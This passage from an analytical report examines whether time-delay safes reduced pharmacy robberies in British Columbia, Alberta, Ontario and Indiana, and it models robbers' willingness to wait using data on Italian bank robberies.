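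Casteel and Peek-Asa also found larger reductions for programmes based on store design, cash control and training than for those that included equipment systems. This fits the Nashville result, although the shops that bought equipment may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Some programmes may also have been carried out too poorly to have much effect. In the six studies that reported compliance, shops followed the plans less than 30% of the time on average, and three of the five studies of new equipment did not monitor whether it was working.

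## Pharmacies in British Columbia after the 2015 safe rule

Many of the American shops in these studies never carried out the security plans that researchers drew up for them. In British Columbia, the regulator could make pharmacies comply because it licenses every community pharmacy in the province. From 15 September 2015, it required all of them (more than 1,240, according to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC*) to keep their narcotics in a time-delay safe. Robberies then fell steeply, and regulators elsewhere in Canada have cited the province as proof that the safes work.

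### Why robbers chose pharmacies

A pharmacy offered a robber far more than a convenience store did. When the rule was announced, Vancouver's police chief, Adam Palmer, said some robbers had taken $10,000 worth of drugs in 90 seconds, CTV News reported. The 7-Eleven robbers interviewed decades earlier had set their minimum at about $100. Police officers told Andresen, Mann and colleagues that the pharmacy robbers were often low-level drug dealers, who would already have had customers for what they stole (*An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, 2019).

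Pharmacy robbers in British Columbia carried guns, knives, machetes, crowbars and pepper spray. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Time-delay safes across BC to reduce pharmacy robberies* (2015) reports that 92% of robberies involved a weapon. In Vancouver, pharmacy robberies rose by 160% between 2012 and 2013, according to the College's *College Wins Regulatory Excellence Award for Pharmacy Security* (2018). The Vancouver police took the problem to the College, which set up a working group with police officers and pharmacists.

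### What the rule required

*Community Pharmacy and Telepharmacy Security*, the College policy that contains the safe rule, required a real metal safe that was anchored in place and had a delay of at least five minutes. Staff could open it only to put something in or take something out. Pharmacies posted signs at every external entrance and at the dispensary counter telling visitors that they had cameras, held limited amounts of the drugs robbers wanted and kept their narcotics in a time-delay safe.

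According to Andresen and colleagues, pharmacies also had to keep camera recordings for at least 30 days and install motion sensors in the dispensary. The dispensary needed a monitored alarm and physical barriers, such as locked gates, if the public could enter the premises when no pharmacist was there, as in a supermarket that stays open after its pharmacy counter closes.

Sources differ on how long pharmacies had to comply. Andresen and colleagues write that existing pharmacies had three years from September 2015 to meet all the requirements. But the College's *New Requirements for Community Pharmacy Security Coming Soon!* (2017) allows three years only for the physical barriers, starting on 21 April 2017, when the College turned its policy into a bylaw. The College's 2015 announcements mention no grace period for the safes. Andresen and colleagues' data end in April 2017, so the barrier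 requirement can have affected few of the robberies they counted.

### The College's counts

The College's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016) reports 39 robberies in 2014, 41 from January to 14 September 2015, and 8 in the next ten months. The College's *The Year in Review* (2016) reports 44 for all of 2015 and 5 for 2016. Subtracting 41 from 44 leaves three robberies between 14 September and the end of 2015.

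| Period | Robberies | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 39 | 3.3 |
| 1 January to 14 September 2015 | 41 | 4.8 |
| 15 September to 31 December 2015 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | 5 | 0.4 |

The two sets of figures are consistent if all five robberies of 2016 happened before mid-July. Over the whole table, the monthly average fell from 3.9 before the rule to 0.5 after it, a drop of 87%. The College first counted seven robberies in 2016, then reclassified two as thefts. Counting those two as robberies would make the drop 83%.

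Robbery was rare for any one pharmacy even before the rule. The 39 robberies in 2014 amount to a rate of about 31 per 1,000 pharmacies, close to the 1988 rate for Victoria's betting shops, which had by then used cash controls for a decade.

According to the College, robbers left with narcotics in most of the earlier robberies because the drugs were within easy reach, but after the rule took effect, none obtained narcotics from a pharmacy that was using its safe correctly. This suggests that the robbers who still came were unwilling to wait five minutes, although the College did not report how many of the eight robberies were at pharmacies using their safes correctly.

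### A break in level and a break in trend

Andresen and colleagues used police records instead of the College's counts. The Vancouver Police Department supplied monthly figures for four regions: the city of Vancouver, the rest of the Lower Mainland, Vancouver Island and the Interior. The Vancouver series starts in January 2001 and the others in January 2006.

They analysed each region with a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more from month to month than they would if robberies happened independently of one another. In simplified form, their model was:

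log(expected robberies in a month) = a + b × (rule in force) + c × (months since the rule) + earlier trend + season and length of month

The number *b* measures a break in level, a sudden step up or down when the rule begins. *c* measures a break in trend, a change in how fast robberies rise or fall from month to month. Suppose a region has a steady four robberies a month. A downward break in level of 50% would cut that to two at once, and it would stay there. A downward break in trend of 20% a month would cut it to 3.2 after one month, 2.6 after two and 0.3 after a year.

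For each region, Andresen and colleagues first ran a model with every variable. They then removed the least significant variables one at a time to get a reduced model.

| Region | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Immediate fall of 83% (significant at 5%) | Immediate fall of 94% (significant at 1%) |
| Rest of the Lower Mainland | No significant change | Fall of 20% a month (significant at 1%) |
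| Interior | Fall of 20% a month (significant only at 10%) | Fall of 19% a month (significant only at 10%) |
| Vancouver Island | No significant change | No significant change |

The Vancouver result is the strongest, but its size is uncertain. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 96% for the full model's estimate and 80% to 98% for the reduced model's. The second interval is probably too narrow because Andresen and colleagues used the same data to choose the variables, which the interval doesn't account for.

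The two Vancouver estimates are closer than they look. Besides a step, the full model includes a break in trend, estimated as a further fall of about 11% a month, though this was not statistically significant. If that estimate is right, robberies would have been about 95% below the expected number after ten months. The reduced model has no break in trend, so its single step covers the whole period after the rule.

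Both percentages compare actual robberies with a projection. In the reduced model, robberies in Vancouver had been growing by 2.6% a month, or about 36% a year, and the 94% is how far actual robberies fell below the number projected if that growth had continued. If robberies would have levelled off anyway, the true effect was smaller.

In the rest of the Lower Mainland, the evidence is weaker than the 1% significance level suggests. The number of months since the rule was the only variable left in the reduced model, so Andresen and colleagues were in effect assuming that robberies had no trend before the rule. They describe robberies there as unstable but declining since 2009, so some of the fall they attribute to the rule may be a continuation of that decline. They found no significant change in the full model, which allowed for an earlier trend.

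They did allow for the Interior's earlier trend, which had been upward until 2014. The confidence interval for the monthly change runs from a fall of 37% to a rise of 4%, so the data suggest a decline but do not establish one.

Vancouver Island had too few robberies for the method to detect much. The estimated change in level was a 9% rise, but the confidence interval runs from a 96% fall to a thirtyfold increase, so the result doesn't show whether the safes worked there. Andresen and colleagues reasonably attribute this uncertainty to the low counts.

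### The 94% figure

The 94% is therefore an estimate for one city from one of two models. Andresen and colleagues did not estimate an effect for the whole province. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, which had commissioned the evaluation, correctly reported the figure in 2018 as the drop in Vancouver. Regulators in provinces that later copied the rule applied it to all of British Columbia. ACP wrote in 2022 that British Columbia's standards had reduced pharmacy robberies by 94%, and the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *3 Ways Time-Delayed Safes Make Pharmacies and Communities Safer* (2023) gives the same number for the province. So does OPA, though it lists the cameras, sensors and other measures that came with the safes.

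A different set of counts gives the same percentage. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* (2024), citing the broadcaster CBC, reports that robberies in British Columbia fell from 36 in 2013/14 to 2 in 2016/17, a drop of 94%. The match looks like a coincidence. The College's figure compares two single years without allowing for the trend, and the British Columbia regulator's own figures imply a somewhat smaller drop of 87%. The 94% figure is therefore close to how much robberies fell in the province, but it does not measure the effect of the rule.

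### Other explanations for the fall

Andresen and colleagues say that their design cannot prove that the rule caused the fall in robberies. One difficulty is that robberies in Vancouver seem to have started falling in 2014, a year before the rule. They reply that April and July 2013 had unusually many robberies, and that with ordinary numbers in those months, the peak and much of the apparent decline after it would disappear.

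The College's counts support them on this point. Across the province, the monthly robbery rate was almost 50% higher in the first part of 2015 than in 2014. Pharmacies may have reported robberies to the College more diligently while it was preparing the rule, but those figures show no clear province-wide decline. In his thesis on the same subject, Mann (2017) also described a sudden decrease in the fall of 2015.

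The study also had no control group. Andresen and colleagues compared pharmacy robberies with all robberies in Vancouver, which had been declining since 1998. Pharmacy robberies had risen while robbery in general fell, so the general decline does not explain their sudden drop in 2015. Pharmacies in a province without the rule, where robbers wanted the same drugs, would have been a more informative comparison.

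A few arrests could also produce a sudden drop. Local police leaders told Andresen and colleagues that no change in police activity could account for the fall, but they might not have considered catching one or two busy robbers a change. *Pharmacy robberies* (Mui, 2023) describes a man who robbed a Vancouver pharmacy at gunpoint and was convicted for the sixteenth time. Still, other dealers could have replaced anyone in prison, and Vancouver's counts stayed near zero for a year and a half.

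The most interesting rival explanation is that illicit fentanyl, mostly from China, was reaching the province's drug markets at about this time. A dealer who can buy a strong opioid cheaply has less reason to rob a pharmacy for one. Andresen and colleagues reply that the overdose crisis worsened sharply about a year after the rule, too late to explain the drop. They add that most pharmacies stock fentanyl, so dealers who wanted it would have had a reason to keep robbing them.

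Their first reply is stronger. Fentanyl supply may have grown for some time before deaths did, but the drug market is unlikely to have changed enough within weeks to cut robberies from almost five a month to one. The second reply leaves out price, since nobody needs to rob a pharmacy for a drug that is cheap on the street. Fentanyl is a poor explanation for the drop in autumn 2015, but it is plausibly part of why robberies stayed so low afterwards.

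The evaluation was not independent of the College, which paid for it and whose registrar, Bob Nakagawa, is one of the five authors. Another author, Stephen Thacker, is from the Vancouver police. The paper declares no competing interests on the ground that the College had no part in the design or analysis, which is hard to reconcile with its registrar being a co-author. The raw counts show a large fall even without the regression, but the police and the College supplied those counts.

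### Safes, signs and advertisements

Even if the rule caused the fall, the safes may not explain all of it, because pharmacies were adopting several measures at once. Most of the other measures, however, had little to do with daytime robbery. Motion sensors and monitored alarms mainly protect a dispensary when no pharmacist is there, and existing pharmacies did not yet have to install barriers. Most pharmacies already had cameras, according to the British Columbia Pharmacy Association's *PPP-74 Bylaw* (2016), a letter to the College. For a robber, the main changes in September 2015 were the safe, the sign about it, and a campaign of newspaper, radio and television advertisements about it.

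Those three are harder to tell apart. Andresen and colleagues acknowledge that early advertising may have contributed to the immediate drop in Vancouver, but they did not know when the advertisements ran or how many people saw them. They used 15 September as the starting date because the College told them that the vast majority of pharmacies had complied by then.

In January 2016, the Pharmacy Association complained of "confusion, delay, and substantial expense", though its main objection was to the physical barriers. In a message to pharmacists after the launch, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia only "strongly encouraged" them to keep following the policy until it became a bylaw. The College also had to remind them that a safe left open all day provides no protection.

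Publicity probably mattered a great deal, whether or not most pharmacies installed their safes on time. If many were late, robbers were avoiding some pharmacies that had no working safe, presumably because they had heard that every pharmacy now had one. If most were on time, many must have installed their safes over the spring and summer, when robberies were most frequent. In that case the safes, like the secret alarms in Nashville, did little until robbers knew about them. This is a guess, because the College's counts do not separate pharmacies with safes from those without.

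The College warned that a pharmacy that left its safe open could put others at risk, since a robber who succeeds there has less reason to believe the signs at other pharmacies. Signs at the Florida convenience stores had no detectable benefit, but the owners there had put them up individually. In British Columbia, every pharmacy had the same sign, and a robber had probably seen the advertisement too.

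The figures cannot show whether the wait itself deterred robbers or whether they concluded that they couldn't get the drugs. The sign mentioned both the delay and the limited stock. A robber who plans to leave within 90 seconds may see no difference between a safe that opens in five minutes and one that never opens.

### Break-ins after hours

While robberies fell, the College recorded an increase in pharmacy break-ins in 2016 and used it to argue for physical barriers. The notice making that argument did not give the size of the increase. Andresen and colleagues could not check whether offenders had switched from robbery to burglary, because the police records system made it impractical to identify pharmacy burglaries across the province. They thought such a switch was unlikely but did not explain why.

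The suspicion is reasonable, because a burglar at night has no staff to threaten and no customers walking in, and he can attack the safe instead of waiting for its timer. Greg Wheeler, who owns three pharmacies in the Interior, told Mui that most of the serious crime against his businesses happens overnight. People have broken into his safes, and some have tried to carry a safe away. In 2021 a burglar threw a rock through a window of his pharmacy in Oliver, reached in to unlock the door and later set the place on fire, causing $400,000 of damage.

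When a man robbed Wheeler's West Kelowna pharmacy, the pharmacist was alone and could not reach the silent alarm because he had stepped away from his computer to serve the man. Even during the day, then, staff cannot always raise the alarm that makes a delay useful. Wheeler's experience does not show that robbers had switched to burglary.

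## Pharmacies in Alberta, Ontario and the United States

British Columbia's rule covered every pharmacy in the province. Alberta and Ontario followed, and their regulators argued that robbers would otherwise seek out the pharmacies without time-delay safes. In the United States each company decided for itself, so a robber could find pharmacies with and without time-delay safes in the same town.

### The chains in Indianapolis

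Indiana had 168 pharmacy robberies in 2015, more than twice as many as in 2014, the Indianapolis Business Journal reported in 2017. The state had cracked down on doctors who overprescribed opioid painkillers, and officials thought the resulting shortage had encouraged robberies. Craig McCartt, a police lieutenant, said juveniles committed 85% of the 2015 robberies in Indianapolis and that adult dealers recruited them with cash and gifts. Drug Topics' *Why so many pharmacy robberies in Indiana?* (2015) describes one robber, thought to be between 10 and 13 years old, who handed over a note listing the pills he wanted.

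The pharmacy chain CVS put time-delay safes in more than 150 stores around Indianapolis in 2015. Walgreens had installed them in Indiana the year before, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies*. The Walgreens safes did not prevent the wave of pharmacy robberies in 2015. They may have steered some robbers towards CVS, which had at least four attempted robberies in Indianapolis on one weekend that March. Without counts for each company, this is only a guess.

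CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019) reports that robberies at its Indianapolis stores had fallen by 70% since the company installed time-delay safes. CVS credits the safes together with other measures. It gives no counts, does not say which periods it compared, and does not compare these stores with similar ones that had no safes. The same details are missing for two other company figures that OPA repeats, a 50% fall at CVS pharmacies in 20 more states and a 76% fall at 1,400 Walgreens stores after 2009.

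The 70% fall is less impressive because CVS seems to have done no better than Indianapolis as a whole. Pharmacy robberies across Indiana fell by 54% in 2016, from about 170 to 78. Indianapolis had 55 that year and 8 by early June 2017, a rate of about 19 a year. Most of the state's robberies took place in the city, so it probably had at least 85 in 2015, which would mean a fall of nearly 80% over two years. These totals include the stores with safes, so they are not a proper comparison group.

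Police and federal prosecutors had also secured indictments of 35 people for 62 of the robberies, and some stores had hired armed guards. McCartt complained in 2015 that two more juveniles appeared whenever his officers arrested one, which suggests that ordinary arrests did little to reduce robberies. But 29 of the 35 people indicted were adults, and if those adults included the recruiters, the indictments may have done much more.

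### Robbers who travelled

Some robbers responded by driving from Indianapolis to small towns, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. In January 2017, two of them threatened staff with a handgun at a pharmacy in Elwood, about 40 miles away, and herded them into a bathroom. Campus Safety's *Indiana Pharmacy Robberies Increase Amid Stronger Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions* (2017), which draws on the same reporting, says the robbers chose smaller pharmacies that they knew might not have safes. The Journal's fuller report does not mention whether the small-town pharmacies had safes. The robbers may have wanted to get away from the Indianapolis police.

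Displacement within Indiana cannot have cancelled out the gains of 2016, because the statewide total fell by 90. But the Elwood robbery came later, and the report has no statewide figure for 2017. Chain Drug Review's *CVS installs time delay safes in its Indiana pharmacies* reports that CVS eventually put safes in all 338 of its pharmacies in the state. The safes protected CVS stores in the small towns but not independent pharmacies, which may have become more attractive to robbers as a result.

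Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Pharmacy robberies and burglaries* argues that if only some pharmacies have safes, robbers will go to the others. This is its answer to owners who have never had a robbery and ask why they should buy a safe. The evidence from Indiana is thin, but British car thieves shifted to older cars when only new ones had steering column locks.

Alberta exempts pharmacies that stock no narcotics from the safe requirement if they make a declaration, and gives them a different sign stating that there are no narcotics on site. Ontario requires these pharmacies to buy a safe too, on the grounds that any pharmacy might stock narcotics later. Alberta's approach seems better value, as long as robbers believe the sign.

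Even when a rule covers every pharmacy, robbers can turn to burglary instead. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Series of Pharmacy Break-Ins* (2025) describes seven break-ins at privately owned pharmacies in southwest Ohio and Indiana within about three weeks, all between midnight and 5 a.m. The burglars used a crowbar on doors and safes. However, there is no evidence that they were robbers who had given up on daytime hold-ups.

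### Calgary and Edmonton

Calgary had 4 pharmacy robberies in the year to August 2020 and 89 in the year to August 2021, according to Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Council approves policy requiring community pharmacies to install time-delayed safes* (2022). Alberta had 68% of the robberies reported to Health Canada in the first half of 2021. The regulator responded with a rule like British Columbia's. Alberta's rule applied to new pharmacies from 1 January 2022 and to existing ones from 1 July.

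Calgary had 89 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 58 in 2022 and 3 in 2023 up to 26 September, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023). The College's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023) reports that 14 of the 2022 robberies happened after the July deadline.

| Period | Robberies in Calgary | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 89 | 7.4 |
| January to June 2022 | 44 | 7.3 |
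| July to December 2022 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 1 January to 26 September 2023 | 3 | 0.3 |

The timing of the drop in robberies is good evidence that the rule worked. Robberies continued at the same rate for eighteen months, then fell by about two thirds in the half-year after the deadline and almost to zero the year after. They did not fall while pharmacies were still installing their safes, which fits the regulator's view that robbers just go elsewhere when only some pharmacies have safes. Robberies could also have held steady because most owners waited until June to buy a safe.

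The Ontario College of Pharmacists reported an 80% decrease in robberies in Calgary, but it compared 14 robberies in six months with 89 in twelve. Adjusted for the shorter period, the decrease was 69%. The 2023 figure is much lower, but it is also close to the 4 robberies in the year before the wave began, so robberies in Calgary may have been returning to their normal level.

Edmonton provides weaker support. The city had 39 robberies in 2021, 10 in 2022 and none after April 2022, so they stopped at least two months before the deadline. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Protect your pharmacy team members and patients* (2021) reports 25 by 20 April 2021, which leaves only 14 for the rest of that year. The rule cannot explain the fall from 39 to 10, because no pharmacy had to have a safe yet. Safes that owners bought voluntarily may have helped, since the Rexall chain had them in all its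 Alberta pharmacies by the summer of 2021.

All three Calgary pharmacies robbed in 2023 had left their safes open. Some of the robbers could have chosen a pharmacy for that reason, since robbers often look over a pharmacy beforehand, as the Edmonton detective David Green told ACP. If a quarter of the city's pharmacies left their safes open, the probability that three robberies would all hit open safes by chance would be under 2%, but the real proportion is unknown. The police may also have left out attempts in which the robber found the safe locked and went away. In that case, the three robberies would show only that robbers get more from an open safe.

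The Calgary police also set up an online chat group where pharmacists received descriptions of suspects and vehicles soon after a robbery, and they urged pharmacies to buy better cameras. Both measures could have led to arrests, and the chat group also reminded staff to keep their safes locked.

### Toronto and Peel

Ontario's rule took effect as soon as the regulator's board approved it on 21 March 2023, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *March 2023 Board Report* (2023). Pharmacies had to take immediate steps to get a time-delay safe or add a delay to a safe they already owned. By April 2024, all of the province's roughly 4,900 pharmacies had reported using a time-delay safe.

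Global News (2024) reported that Toronto had 49 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. There were 10 by early April 2024, compared with 60 by the same time in 2023, which the police announced as an 82% decrease. But early 2023 was an exceptionally bad period, and most of the fall had happened by the end of that year. Only 34 of the 94 robberies in 2023 took place after early April, so the monthly rate fell from about 18 to 4, and then to 3 in early 2024. The monthly average for 2021 was also about 4, so robberies had roughly returned to their level before the 2022 increase.

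The drop began at about the time of the rule, when many pharmacies had hardly had time to install a safe. Toronto police had also recently arrested ten people over 26 robberies in the Toronto area between 8 December 2022 and 10 February 2023, CP24 reported. Even if all 26 took place in the city and after New Year, other robbers would have committed 34 of the 60 in early 2023, more than three times the total for early 2024. The arrests may explain much of the fall, but probably not all of it.

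In Peel, the region that includes Mississauga, robberies rose by 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, then fell by 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024, according to Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025). The police give only percentages, but if Peel had 10 robberies in 2020, it would have had about 33, 167, 68 and 17 in the next four years. Robberies in 2024 were therefore still about 70% more frequent than in 2020.

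Peel police also report that 75% of attempted robberies in 2025, up to early November, failed. Attempts evidently continued, and we would need the number of attempts and the success rate in earlier years to know whether the safes had stopped robbers.

Pharmacy robbery totals for Toronto and Calgary in 2025 and 2026 do not seem to be public, and the Ontario College of Pharmacists still cites the early 2024 figure for Toronto. Robberies have continued, and *Hamilton police release images of suspect in knifepoint robbery at pharmacy* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that a man stole medication from a pharmacy in Stoney Creek, Ontario, on 16 August 2026.

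### What the repetition adds

Pharmacy robberies fell in British Columbia after its 2015 rule, in Calgary after the 2022 deadline and in Toronto after the 2023 rule. Because the dates differ, a nationwide change is unlikely to have caused all three falls. Toronto is also a rough comparison group for Calgary. Calgary's rate dropped by two thirds in the second half of 2022, when Toronto had no mandate and was about to have its worst few months. If cheap street opioids had made pharmacy robbery pointless across Canada, robberies should have fallen in Toronto then too.

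Seeing robberies fall in several provinces does less to rule out the possibility that they would have fallen from a peak anyway, because all three regulators acted in response to rising robberies. The police forces that pressed for the safes were also trying to catch the robbers and warning pharmacies about them. Each province therefore had much the same sequence of a robbery wave, a police effort, publicity and safes, and another province with that sequence would leave the same doubt. A better test would be a province that adopted the rule in a quiet period, or one that assigned different deadlines to different towns at random. Saskatchewan required safes in new pharmacies from November 2022 and in the rest a year later, so its monthly robbery counts would be useful if it had no wave of its own.

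The mandates probably reduced robberies in Calgary and Toronto, because robbery waves in two distant cities are unlikely to have both ended on their own so soon after their regulators acted. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the Toronto figures in particular do not separate the effect of the safes from the effect of announcing that every pharmacy would have one.

### Whether the wait endangers staff

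The Alberta College of Pharmacy advises staff to give a robber what he wants and not to obstruct him. With a time-delay safe, they cannot give him the narcotics for at least five minutes. Many pharmacy workers told the regulator during its consultation that this would make robberies more dangerous. Jakleen Abdelmalak, a Mississauga pharmacist, raised the same worry with insauga after going through two robberies in three days in April 2022. In her experience, robbers arrive anxious, and they might take the delay as a sign that the pharmacist has called the police. She still thought the safes should deter most robbers.

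The Calgary police and the RCMP, Canada's federal police, reported no increase in violence where such safes were already in use, as the Edmonton police had. Police also told the Alberta regulator that robberies had fallen at convenience stores with the safes. James Morrison, chair of the Ontario regulator's board, responded in 2024 to social media claims that the safes increased risk. He wrote that there was "no evidence to support this" and that the province's police chiefs still endorsed the rule. He was more worried about pharmacies, especially independents, that failed to put up signs, and said that signs were often missing from news photographs of robbed pharmacies.

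Neither regulator has published injury figures, and the police gave none with their assurances. Morrison's statement is therefore true but not very reassuring, because nobody seems to have compared injuries per robbery before and after the safes were introduced. Any comparison would have to take into account that robberies were often violent before the safes. Early in Calgary's wave of robberies, the City of Calgary reported that no pharmacy employee had been physically injured, but by January 2022 the Alberta regulator said robbers had tied up and assaulted staff. CTV News' *Pharmacist thrown to the ground, assaulted during robbery* describes two men who threw a pharmacist in Newmarket, Ontario, to the floor as she was closing and shouted at her to tell them where the safe was. They took money from the till and left within minutes.

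A robber may also give up when told of the delay. Global News' *Attempted Richmond Hill pharmacy robbery foiled by safe-timer delay* describes two masked men, one with a knife, who went behind the counter of an Ontario pharmacy. The pharmacist explained that the safe was on a timer, and they fled with nothing. Nobody was hurt. The safes are meant to work this way, but a single case does not show how often they do.

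Even if the wait makes an individual robbery more dangerous, staff as a whole may be safer. Toronto had a sixth as many robberies in early 2024 as in early 2023. If the safes caused the entire fall, each remaining robbery would have to be more than six times as dangerous before total injuries increased. If they caused half of it, each would have to be more than three and a half times as dangerous. Police should have noticed an increase that large, but they could easily have missed a doubling. A doubling would still matter a great deal to the staff of a pharmacy that was robbed despite the safe.

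The length of the delay involves a similar trade-off. The Alberta regulator passes on police advice to match the delay to the usual police response time, which is seven to nine minutes in large cities, and suggests setting the lock to ten. At the legal minimum of five minutes, a robber who waits can often leave before the police arrive. A ten-minute delay gives the police a better chance of catching him, but staff spend longer with him and may still be inside when the police confront him.

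### What the safes cost, and who has to wait

OPA listed two time-delay safes in January 2023, at about C$1,700 and C$2,450 before tax and delivery. At those prices, one safe for every pharmacy in Ontario would have cost C$8 million to C$12 million in total. The real cost was probably lower, because some pharmacies already had suitable safes and others could fit a delay to an existing one. In Alberta, pharmacy owners paid for the safes themselves, according to Rocky Mountain Outlook. Peter Macek, the regulator's council president at the time, recalled that the expense and the wait for drugs frustrated some pharmacists at first.

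The delay also affects patients. When Rexall introduced its safes in Alberta, CTV News' *Seeing a tripling of opioid robberies* reported that customers should expect slightly longer waits. The Ontario College of Pharmacists wrote that other provinces had found no significant effect on waiting times, and pharmacy chains told the Alberta regulator that the disruption was minimal. These are impressions from regulators and companies, neither of which gave measured waiting times. Even if staff do other work while the timer runs, a patient who arrives in pain just after the safe has closed still has to wait.

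This inconvenience can also undermine the protection by leading staff to leave safes open. Green told ACP that he understood why they did, since it saved them from opening and closing the door for every prescription. Pharmacies that frequently dispense narcotics save more time this way, but a robber is also likely to find more drugs in their open safes.

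## Italian bank robberies timed by the minute

Canadian pharmacies had fewer robberies after regulators required time-delay safes, but we cannot tell from robbery counts how much a robber minds waiting. We can estimate this from Italian bank records. After each robbery, the branch manager recorded how many minutes it lasted, how much the robbers took and whether the police arrested anyone. In *Optimising Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2019) used such records to study how a robber chooses between leaving with what he has and collecting money for another minute.

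Mastrobuoni and Rivers analysed 4,969 Italian bank robberies from 2005 to 2007. Italy had about 3,000 a year at the time, more than the rest of Europe combined. On average, a robbery lasted 4.27 minutes and brought in €8,732 per robber, and 6.6% of robberies led to an arrest. The robbers had firearms in only 15% of cases and knives or makeshift weapons in another 70%. In the rest they only made threats, typically in a note to the teller.

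Mastrobuoni and Rivers left out the 4.3% of robberies that lasted more than half an hour, because those robbers were probably targeting the vault instead of the tellers' cash. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed many of the robbers who may have been willing to wait for a safe to open.

### When robbers left and when police caught them

The most common length was three minutes, and 62% of the robberies lasted no longer than that. The times are approximate because managers evidently rounded them. They recorded 185 robberies of ten minutes, but only 12 of nine minutes and 4 of eleven.

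Robberies that lasted five minutes or less account for 84% of the arrests. Most robberies were that short, so this does not show that short robberies are riskier. Police made 59% of the arrests during the robbery and the rest after the robbers had left the bank.

The last column of this table shows the estimated risk of arrest inside the bank. We calculated it by subtracting the expected later arrests from Mastrobuoni and Rivers' minute-by-minute counts. We assumed that every robber who got out had the same 2.8% chance of a later arrest, because Mastrobuoni and Rivers found almost no link between time inside and later arrest.

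| Minutes inside | Robberies still under way at the start | Arrests, including later ones | Estimated chance of being caught inside, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4,969 | 91 | 0.6% |
| 3–5 | 3,565 | 183 | 1.5% |
| 6–10 | 602 | 28 | 0.7% |
| 11–30 | 224 | 26 | 0.9% |

The hazard is the chance that the police catch a robber in the next minute if they have not caught him yet. It averages about 0.9% over all the minutes and is lowest in the first two, presumably because the police need time to arrive.

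The lower figures after five minutes are more surprising. Rounding may explain part of the drop, since a manager who recorded a six-minute robbery as "five" moved any arrest into the earlier group. The robbers who stayed longer were probably also more skilled or had reason to think nobody had raised the alarm. An ordinary robber who had to stay for ten minutes might run a higher risk of arrest than the robbers who chose to.

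### The price of another minute

Mastrobuoni and Rivers treat the robber as someone who picks the best moment to leave. Suppose he collects *y* euros a minute and stays for *t* minutes. *F(t)* is the chance that the police catch him by then, and *D* is the sum he would pay to avoid prison once caught. The robbery is then worth

[1 − F(t)] × y × t − F(t) × D

The first part is his haul multiplied by his chance of escaping with it. The second is the harm prison would do him multiplied by his chance of being caught.

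If he stays slightly longer, he gains at the rate *y* as long as he is free, but he risks losing both the cash in his bag and *D*. Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives

[1 − F(t)] × y = F′(t) × (y × t + D)

Dividing both sides by 1 − F(t) turns F′(t) into the hazard, written λ:

y = λ × (y × t + D)

The best moment for a robber to leave is therefore when the added risk of staying another minute begins to outweigh the extra cash.

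Mastrobuoni and Rivers inferred *D*, which we cannot observe, from how long each robber stayed. A robber who leaves while cash is coming in fast and the risk is low must want very much to avoid prison. They estimated the haul and the hazard for each robbery from details such as the weapons, the number of robbers and the type of branch. They also allowed for differences in skill that the records did not capture.

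The median *D* was about €285,000 if robbers judged by the haul they could have expected, and €208,000 if they judged by the haul they actually got. That is between €67,000 and €130,000 for each year of the likely prison sentence. These estimates are at least plausible, because Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculated that a typical serial bank robber could expect to take about €75,000 a year.

### What a forced wait would cost

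The same formula gives the cost of a minute in which the robber collects nothing. While he waits beside a locked safe, he still runs a risk equivalent to losing λ × (y × t + D) each minute, with no new cash to offset it. If he was about to leave anyway, that amount equals *y*, so each minute of waiting costs him about as much as a minute of collecting would have brought in.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers did not apply their model to waiting, but their averages allow a rough calculation. A haul of €8,732 in 4.27 minutes is about €2,045 a minute. With a hazard of 0.9%, the formula gives a *D* of about €215,000, close to the lower of their two medians for *D*. Five minutes of waiting would cost the robber about €10,000, which is more than the average haul. Using the median haul of €5,300 and the median length of three minutes instead gives about €1,770 a minute, or nearly €9,000 for a five-minute wait.

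The robber can avoid this cost by leaving, so he should wait only if the safe holds enough to make up for it. For a robber who already has the average haul, the safe must hold at least

(e^(λ × w) − 1) × (haul + D)

where *w* is the wait in minutes. The next table shows the result for three robbers who differ in how much they would pay to avoid prison. The first and last figures for *D* are the 5th and 75th percentiles of Mastrobuoni and Rivers' estimates, and the hazard is the 0.9% average throughout.

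| Sum he would pay to avoid prison | Needed for a 5-minute wait | Needed for a 10-minute wait | Needed for a 15-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €2,300 | €4,700 | €7,200 |
| €215,000 | €10,500 | €21,400 | €32,900 |
| €585,000 | €27,700 | €56,700 | €87,000 |

These sums are per robber, so two robbers like the one in the middle row would wait ten minutes for €50,000 but not for €40,000. A bank can therefore discourage them by lengthening the delay or keeping less in the safe.

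Only idle minutes cost robbers this much. If a teller starts the timer as soon as the robbers demand the safe, they can empty the tills while it runs. A robber who would have spent 4.27 minutes at the tills anyway then waits idle for less than a minute under a five-minute delay, which costs him about €1,500. Under a ten-minute delay he waits idle for nearly six minutes, which costs him more than €11,000. A short delay is therefore worth much less in a bank with full tills than in one where robbers have nothing to do while they wait.

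How much an attacker loses by waiting also depends on λ, the hazard of being caught, which was low for the men who waited out the safe's timer in the closed Parkdale betting shop. If the police have no prospect of catching an attacker, λ is zero and the attacker loses only time by waiting.

### Why rob a bank at all?

By the same averages, robbing a bank is hardly worthwhile. Over 4.27 minutes, the robber has a 3.8% chance of being caught inside. If prison costs him €215,000, the expected cost of that risk is about €8,200, nearly the whole haul. When the chance of a later arrest is added, the robbery leaves him about €5,900 worse off on average.

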